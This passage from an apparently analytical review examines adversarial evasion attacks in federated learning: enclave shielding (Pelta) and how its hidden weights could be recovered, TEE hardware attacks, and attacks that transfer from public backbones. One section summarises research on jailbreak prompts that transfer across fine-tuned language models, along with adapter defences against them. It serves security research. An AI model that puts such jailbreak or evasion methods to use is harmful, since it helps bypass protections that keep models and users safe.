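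If the whole model ran inside the enclave, a malicious client could only submit inputs and observe the answers, as a black-box attacker does. But Queyrut and colleagues designed Pelta for TrustZone, where enclaves have at most about 30 MB of memory. The image models they wanted to protect often exceed 500 MB, so Pelta hides only the first layers.

### How Pelta interrupts the gradient calculation

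The attacker uses the chain rule to calculate the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x, working backwards through the network one layer at a time. If u is the output of the first layers, the last step is

∇ₓL = (∂u/∂x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂u

The first factor measures how u changes with each pixel, and Pelta keeps it in the enclave. The second factor, ∂L/∂u, comes from the deeper layers and measures how the loss changes with u.

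Suppose the first layer turns two pixels into u₁ = x₁ − 2x₂ and u₂ = 3x₁ + x₂, and the deeper layers give ∂L/∂u = (1, −1). The gradient for the pixels is then (1 − 3, −2 − 1) = (−2, −3), so the attacker should darken both to raise the loss. If the attacker doesn't know the first layer and guesses its two formulas in the wrong order, it gets (2, 3) and brightens both pixels, which is the worst choice because it lowers the loss the most.

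Hiding a layer in the middle of the network would not work. The device has to pass correct gradients back to the layers before it, so the attacker could read the gradient there and complete the calculation with the weights it can see. Pelta therefore always starts from the input:

1. The image enters the enclave, which runs the first layers.
2. The enclave passes their output to ordinary memory, where the remaining layers finish the classification.
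3. If the device computes gradients, it does so in ordinary memory as far back as ∂L/∂u. The enclave computes the rest and keeps it.

The enclave stores the weights and intermediate results of the first layers, along with the derivatives that link them to the image. The attacker can still see the image, the deeper layers, the model's answer and ∂L/∂u.

### What the tests found

Queyrut and colleagues attacked each model with and without the shield, using 1,000 images that the model classified correctly from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When the shield was on, the attacker stretched ∂L/∂u to the size of the image with a randomly initialised upsampling step and used the result in place of the true gradient. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three of the five attacks. ViT models are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, while ResNet and BiT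 are convolutional networks.

| Model | One-step attack, without → with Pelta | PGD, 20 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 57.2% → 99.3% | 1.2% → 99.2% | 0.0% → 90.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 38.6% → 91.2% | 0.0% → 96.2% | 0.0% → 88.9% |
| ResNet-56 | 23.9% → 75.6% | 0.0% → 81.3% | 0.0% → 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 84.8% → 90.9% | 0.0% → 74.1% | 0.0% → 57.3% |

APGD, a form of PGD that adapts its step size during the attack, is the most informative of the three. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on ballot-reading software, notes that running several similar iterative attacks adds little evidence and that APGD is usually the strongest. Under APGD, the shielded ResNet-56 still misclassified 43% of the images. Queyrut and colleagues think that convolutional networks are harder to protect because ∂L/∂u keeps the layout of the image, so an attacker who stretches it can still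 see roughly where to change the image. They suggest hiding more layers of these networks.

The percentages exclude images that the model misclassified before the attack. On CIFAR-100, for example, ResNet-56 classified 70.0% of ordinary images correctly. Under PGD, it still classified 82.6% of those correctly, or about 58% of all images.

They also protected an ensemble that picks ViT-L/16 or BiT-M-R101x3 at random for each image. They tested it against the Self-Attention Gradient Attack, which follows a weighted mixture of the two models' gradients. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 27.2% without a shield and 98.8% with both models shielded. Shielding only ViT-L/16 gave 49.7%, because the attack then concentrated on BiT-M-R101x3, whose robust accuracy was only 0.3%. With both models shielded, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 90.8% on CIFAR-100 and 87.0% on ImageNet.

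The estimated enclave memory for the ensemble is less than 16 MB, almost all of it for the transformer, but this may be too low. Queyrut and colleagues estimated 16.95 MB for the BiT model in the first version of their work, but only 65 KB in the later one. A gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image takes about 600 KB at the precision they assume, so 65 KB cannot cover everything Pelta is supposed to hide at that image size. If the older figure for BiT is more accurate, the ensemble needs about 32 MB, slightly more than TrustZone offers.

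Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber did not run Pelta in a real enclave. According to the notes on their released code, the defence is written entirely in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and they ran it on a data-centre graphics processor. They expect switching between the enclave and ordinary memory to take milliseconds at most, with more overhead during training, but they leave measuring the speed to future work.

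### Can the attacker replace what is missing?

Pelta does not change the model's answers, so every adversarial example for the unshielded model also works on the shielded one. The high robust accuracy shows only that the simulated attacker failed to find them. Against the shielded ensemble, the attack was about as effective as random noise, which left the CIFAR-10 ensemble with 98.9% accuracy.

Gradient masking defences deprive attackers of useful gradients without making the model more robust, and they have a poor record. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on this effect. They broke six completely and the other partially. The problem persists in newer defences. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"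 Defense*, adapted standard attacks to one and reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real model forwards but, when computing the gradient, replaces any layer that lacks a usable gradient with a similar function that has one. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it often works. Queyrut and colleagues present their upsampling step as an attack of this kind. However, BPDA relies on the replacement behaving like the original layer, which a random upsampling step does not do, so a serious attacker would train the replacement.

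On four of the six shielded CIFAR-10 models, the one-step attack did more damage than 20 steps of PGD, which is a warning sign. Athalye and colleagues explain that an iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and that if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.

The attackers in Athalye and colleagues' study, however, knew the layers they had to approximate, whereas Pelta keeps the weights secret. But an attacker may soon be able to work them out, because the attacker chooses the enclave's input and the next layer runs on its output. Queyrut and colleagues list these outputs among the values to hide, yet also describe taking them out of the enclave so that the rest of the model can run. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who submits (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets back (1, 3) and (−2, 1), which are the layer's four weights.

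The same method should work on the vision transformers. Their hidden part cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a matrix, and adds a fixed vector for the patch's position. An image of zeros reveals the position vectors. The attacker can then work out the matrix from 768 suitably different patches, and four images of 224 × 224 pixels contain 784. An attacker could therefore calculate the exact gradient after submitting five images.

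Queyrut and colleagues hide either two learned operations or one that cannot be reversed, to keep the attacker from recovering the hidden values with certainty. But in the transformers, the two operations combine into a single linear formula with a constant, and the attacker does not need to separate them. In the ResNets, the irreversible operation replaces negative outputs with zero, but the attacker can still use the positive outputs to form equations and solve them. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the general weakness that an attacker who can see both a layer's inputs and its outputs can recover its weights by solving linear equations. Queyrut and colleagues did not test such an attack.

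In reply to the threat of BPDA, Queyrut and colleagues argue that the attacker has only limited time before the next version of the model replaces its copy. This doesn't help once training has finished, and adversarial examples made on an outdated copy usually still work. They also argue that the attacker knows nothing about the first layers and would need training resources like those of the whole federation to replace a large hidden part. This is reasonable when the hidden part is large, but Pelta hides less than 4% of each model. An attacker might also know the first layers from a public model that the federation started from. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the defender train its own first layers. They present Pelta as an addition to other defences, not a replacement, and in that role it could at least make an attack harder.

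### Attacks that do not need the hidden gradient

Queyrut and colleagues concede that Pelta does not protect against black-box attacks. In some of these attacks, the attacker submits many slightly different inputs and observes how the model's answers change. A federated client can do this on its own device as often as the hardware allows.

An attacker can also avoid the shield by training a surrogate on its own data, as Li, Gao and Wang's attacker does. A federated client can build a much better surrogate, because Pelta leaves most of the real model visible. The client can copy the visible layers, add its own first layers and train those until the combined model produces the same outputs as the original.

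Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of reconstruction on five published ways of hiding part of a model. Their attacker begins with a public pretrained model, replaces its layers with the visible ones from the victim, and trains the result on a small number of the victim's answers (fewer than 1% as many as there were training examples). One of the five methods hides the first four layers, which makes it the closest to Pelta. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the reconstructed copy had the following accuracy:

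| What the enclave hides | Accuracy of the attacker's copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% |
| The first four layers | 93.9% |
| The whole model | 19.9% |

Hiding the first layers sometimes protects the model better than this. With ResNet34 on the same data, the copy's accuracy was only 30.9%. But across 20 combinations of network and dataset, a method that hides the first layers had to hide 93.5% of the computation on average to protect the model as well as hiding all of it. These figures measure how well the copy classifies images, not how well adversarial examples transfer from it, though an accurate copy that shares most of its weights with the victim would probably make a good surrogate.

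### Better ways of dividing the model

In *TEESlice*, the owner starts with a public model, leaves it unchanged outside the enclave, and trains small private additions that run inside. The usual approach is to train the model first and then choose which parts to hide. The enclave also encrypts the values it passes out, using a fresh random mask each time, so the attacker cannot collect pairs of inputs and outputs. On average, only 3.4% of the computation runs in the enclave. The method protects what the owner learned from private data, but it was not designed to prevent evasion, and an attacker can use the public part as an initial surrogate.

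Masks have to be prepared in advance, which takes a lot of computation, and shortcuts can make the system insecure. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) presents an algebraic attack that combines information from several queries to exploit such a shortcut in language-model systems. *Amulet* (2025) reports that researchers found serious flaws in earlier schemes that disguised the visible layers instead of hiding them.

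The alternative is to hide the whole model, which is becoming practical for small models. *TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) compressed the vision transformer DeiT-Small from 83 MB to 3.5 MB and ran all of it in TrustZone on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer for robots and vehicles. The compressed model needed 22 MB of enclave memory and took about 1.1 seconds per image, almost the same as the original on the device's graphics processor. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.3% to 96.5%. The test covered only classification, but a federated client also has to train the model, which takes more memory.

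Cheaper devices have much less secure memory. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) puts it at tens of kilobytes on low-end chips, while Pelta needs an estimated 12 to 15 MB for the transformers whose memory use Queyrut and colleagues report. Nvidia's recent data-centre processors can protect entire large models, but Li, Zhang and colleagues put the price of one at about $30,000 in June 2024, which a hospital or bank might pay but a phone owner would not.

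Black-box attacks would remain possible even if the enclave hid the whole model. When Wilson and colleagues tested a larger transformer, DeiT-B, adversarial attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time with full access to the model and 60.0% of the time without full access. The enclave therefore makes attacks harder, but a client would still be unsafe if an attacker could try several inputs.

### Can the owner break into the enclave?

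Queyrut and colleagues assume the enclave is "impregnable" and exclude side-channel attacks, which may use timing or patterns of memory access. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of such attacks, lists Intel SGX and TrustZone as targets.

Physical attacks have also become cheaper. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks on server processors, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device inserted between the memory modules and their slots. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both exploit the deterministic memory encryption of current enclaves, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker can recognise repetitions. An older consumer version of SGX resisted this because its encryption changed with every write. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail equipment costs less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret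 attestation keys even from fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker could pass off an ordinary program as an enclave, and a federated server might then send it the hidden weights.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack but announces no fix, because AMD does not intend its enclaves to withstand physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres are better protected because the attacker has to install the device by hand. In federated learning, however, the attacker may own the machine. A hospital's insiders have the access needed to install the device if the hospital trains on its own servers, but usually not if it rents machines from a cloud provider.

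Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on one generation of AMD server chips that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. These recent attacks were on servers, so they don't show that phones are equally easy to break into. But under FedAvg all clients have the same hidden layers, so one client with a vulnerable device could reveal them to attackers everywhere.

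*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) argues that federated learning does not need enclaves to keep secrets, and that using them for this exposes them to side-channel attacks. It proposes that the hardware prove only that each client has trained correctly. This would help against poisoning, but an internal evader trains correctly, so a defence against it has to rely on the secrecy that the paper proposes to give up.

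## What changes when clients fine-tune a shared pretrained model?

If clients fine-tune a public model, an outsider may be able to attack their models about as well as another client could, because anyone can download most of the weights in the finished models. Taking part in the training gives an attacker a bigger advantage if the clients change all the weights, train the model to resist attacks, or start from a private model.

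### What the clients share

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. It is expensive to train all the weights of a large model and send them to the server every round, so clients often freeze the original weights and train a small addition, called an adapter. A common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA

W stays fixed, and the clients train only B and A. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many.

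*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes systems in which the server averages the clients' A and B matrices separately and then multiplies the averages. The result differs slightly from the average of the clients' products. If one client has A = B = 1 and another has A = B = 3, the average product is 5, but the product of the averages is 4. Qi and colleagues use a variant in which A never changes, so the two methods agree if all clients have the same A. In both versions, the clients, including the attacker, receive a shared adapter.

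For their largest vision transformer, Qi and colleagues train 1.15 million weights instead of 292 million. Even if every client had its own adapter, more than 99% of the weights would be identical. In their method, *Lorica*, clients share the adapter, but each keeps its own classifier (the part that turns features into class scores) and later retrains a few layers on its own data. A malicious client would therefore have the pretrained model and the shared adapter, but would have to guess another client's classifier and retrained layers.

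Clients can also learn prompts. *BadPromptFL* (2025) describes this for CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing it with short texts. The clients leave CLIP unchanged and train a few extra input vectors, which its text encoder processes along with each label.

Some security research on federated fine-tuning deals with poisoning. For example, *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise malicious LoRA updates, but an internal evader does not send any.

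### Attacks made on a public vision model

Four studies measured how well attacks transfer between a pretrained model and models fine-tuned from it. None used federated learning, because the researchers fine-tuned each copy separately and did not average the updates.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, took three public vision transformers and tuned them to classify ImageNet photographs, either with LoRA or by training all the weights. They then crafted adversarial examples on the original models in two ways. One attack changes the image until the model's features differ as much as possible from those of the unaltered image, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's task. The other uses a classifier trained on top of the original model. The table gives accuracy on altered images from ten easily distinguished classes:

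| Model | Attack on | Original model with a new classifier | Tuned with LoRA | All weights tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | features | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| DINOv2 | classifier | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | features | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MAE | classifier | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | features | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| MSN | classifier | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

LoRA gave almost no protection, while tuning all the weights stopped most of the attacks. But ImageNet has over a million training images, enough to change the weights substantially. A client that tuned all its weights on a few hundred images might stay much closer to the original model. The perturbations were also small, with a root-mean-square change of about 1% of the pixel range, and larger ones might have transferred better.

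A much larger study comes from Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. A backbone is a pretrained network that turns images into features. They tuned 352 models from 21 backbones on four datasets, training either all the weights or only one or three new classification layers. They did not test LoRA. In about 20,000 comparisons, they attacked each model with examples made on other models from the same backbone. They also tried a "backbone attack", which uses PGD on the backbone alone to maximise

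1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) and f(x′) are the features of the original and altered images.

When the victim had trained only new classification layers, the transferred attacks were nearly as strong as white-box attacks. This is expected because the victim's backbone computes exactly the same features as the attacker's, so an attack that distorts those features affects any classifier that relies on them. When the victim had tuned all its weights, examples made on other tuned models worked much less well.

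Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack was highly effective even then, which conflicts with the results of Pulfer and colleagues. The amount of training data may explain the difference, because their largest datasets have 50,000 training images. They present most of their results as graphs. They also count every wrong answer as a success for the attacker, including mistakes the victim would have made without the attack.

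They also report that the backbone attack beat a strong black-box attack, but they allowed the black-box attack only ten queries per image, and they say such attacks typically need between 1,000 and 100,000. The comparison with white-box attacks is more informative.

An attacker benefited most from knowing whether the victim had tuned all its weights or only the classifier. Knowing the victim's dataset was the next most useful, and the number of new layers hardly mattered. A federated client would usually know how the others train, and would have data for the same task.

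In another test with one backbone, the attacker copied the victim's whole training recipe except the batch size, and on average did no better than the backbone attack. Arakelyan and colleagues describe this attacker as knowing everything except the weights, but its models started from the same backbone as the victim's. The test therefore suggests that the recipe adds little once an attacker has the backbone, though it doesn't show whether the recipe could replace the backbone.

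### Language models tuned from one base

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, studied adversarial prompts, which make a language model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They took eight public chat models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters and tuned five versions of each, for tasks such as following instructions, programming and mathematics. The attacker had the original model and other models tuned from it, but could not even send queries to the victim. The table gives success rates for 100 harmful requests, averaged over the five versions of each model:

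| Attack | Made with access to | Success rate across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| A standard method | the original model | 9–40% |
| The same method | the victim's own weights | 30–70% |
| The paper's own method | the original model and others tuned from it | 63–89% |

Transfer was moderate with the standard method. The new method did much better, and on all eight models it beat the standard method even when the standard method had the victim's weights. The transfer rate here is the share of all prompts that work on both the original model and the victim. It is stricter than the rate Li, Gao and Wang used for federated image classifiers, which excludes attacks that failed on the original model.

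LoRA did not protect the models here either. The new method's success rate was 66–85% against models tuned with LoRA and 62–83% against models tuned for the same task without it. Tuning without LoRA protected the vision models of Pulfer and colleagues but not these language models, perhaps because tuning changed the language models less or because the attack was designed to find prompts that work on many tuned versions.

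The attack was usually more successful when the attacker had the pretrained model the clients had started from. But prompts made on an unrelated chat model still often worked more than 60% of the time, so some of the risk would remain even if the attacker didn't know which model that was.

### Adapters trained as a defence

In *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, adversarial prompts made on three original language models never succeeded against versions fitted with the paper's LoRA adapter. The adapter was no larger than usual. Like the adapters that Pulfer and colleagues tested, it had a rank of 8 and modified the query and value matrices in the attention layers. The difference lies in what the adapter learned. Tan and colleagues trained theirs for an ordinary task, whereas Du and colleagues trained theirs on harmful requests, so that an attacker's search either fails or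 ends in prompts containing rare "trap" tokens that the defender can recognise.

The reported success rate also excludes every successful prompt that the defender could trace. One attack designed for transfer produced harmful answers in 30% of attempts against the adapted models, compared with an average of 69% against the originals. Its reported rate against the adapted models is zero because the defender traced every success. Prompts made on the original models have no particular reason to contain trap tokens, so their failure to transfer is probably real, but the zero is not a raw success rate.

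Teaching a model to refuse is less reliable. Du and colleagues trained models to give ordinary refusals, using the same harmful requests and LoRA settings. One attack's success rate fell from 29% to 14% on one model and from 49% to 20% on another, but stayed at about 61% on the third.

A federation could give its clients a defensive adapter, but a malicious client would receive it too. In a test on one model with one attack, an attacker who knew all the trap tokens still failed. This is encouraging, but a stronger attack might succeed, as stronger attacks often have against defenses that rely on gradient masking.

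The defence that Tan and colleagues propose would be harder to use in a federation. Before fine-tuning, the owner secretly rearranges and rescales the original model's weights without changing its answers. On four models, this reduced the success rate of their attack from 67–89% to 18–31%. Federated clients would need the rearranged model in order to train, so a malicious client could use that version to craft its prompts. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the protected model might be able to approximate the secret changes.

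### Results from federated fine-tuning

An undefended CLIP model is easy to attack. Pulfer and colleagues reduced its accuracy on one set of photographs from 56.0% to 0.03%. In *FedAPT*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make CLIP more robust through federated adversarial training. Each client had ten ImageNet classes that no other client had, with eight images per class. The clients kept CLIP frozen and trained text prompts and a small network that turns those prompts into prompts for the image encoder.

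Clients cannot generate adversarial examples for classes missing from their own data, so Zhai and colleagues give every client a numerical summary of all the clients' labels. This raised robust accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points across 11 datasets.

The finished model had a robust accuracy of 28.4% on ImageNet against 100 steps of PGD, compared with 19.6% for the best competing method. Averaged over 15 datasets, the figures were 27.8% and 21.2%. The CW attack reduced the new method's average to 16.9%. These accuracies are low for a perturbation budget of only 1/255, an eighth of what is usual for CIFAR-10.

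Zhai and colleagues attacked the shared model directly and did not test whether one client could attack another. But all clients receive the same prompts and small network, so any of them could carry out this attack.

Adapters can also learn robustness. In preliminary tests without federated learning, Qi and colleagues found that a medium-sized vision transformer reached 61.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training with LoRA, compared with 59.0% when they trained all the weights. For a smaller convolutional network, LoRA did worse than training all the weights (48.2% compared with 54.4%). In a federated test, clients' models were more robust on average when clients shared only the adapters and kept their own classifiers than when they shared everything.

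### How much does taking part add?

If the original model is public, outsiders have it too, and a participant's extra advantage comes from the shared adapter and from knowing how the clients train. Qi and colleagues make part of this distinction, calling an attacker who has only the public model "grey-box" and one who has the victim's tuned weights "white-box". A participant in their system would fall in between, because it has the shared adapter but not the victim's classifier.

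The vision experiments give a rough limit on this advantage. Attacks made on the original model left the LoRA-tuned models with 5–16% accuracy, so a participant could lower it by at most another 5–16 percentage points. Models with all their weights tuned kept 76–92% accuracy under attack, so a participant who received those weights could gain much more. For the language models, the standard method succeeded 20–41 percentage points more often with the victim's weights than with only the original model. A participant would gain less than that if the victim had personalised its model.

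These estimates apply to a federation only if the outsider knows which public model the clients used, the clients' training leaves their models close to it, and the altered input reaches the victim intact. Pulfer and colleagues note that resizing or flipping an image can defeat their attack. Averaging could move the shared adapter nearer to the original model or further away, but none of the four transfer studies tested this. Attacks between clients may be easier than the attacks in these experiments, because clients that share an adapter have more in common than copies tuned separately.

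Xiong and colleagues write that one malicious client can carry out the attack regardless of the victim model's parameters or structure. The results for fully fine-tuned models suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for an attacker who has only the original pretrained model.

A defence can increase the advantage an attacker gains by taking part. Adversarial training protected Kim and colleagues' clients much better against outsiders than against participants. Adversarial fine-tuning could have a similar effect by making the public model a poorer surrogate for outsiders, while participants would still receive the hardened adapter.

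If the original model is private, an outsider has neither the model nor the adapter. For example, a group of hospitals might train a model on its own scans and keep it private. Each hospital needs a copy to compute its updates, so any of them could use that copy to attack the others, including those that had personalised their models with LoRA.
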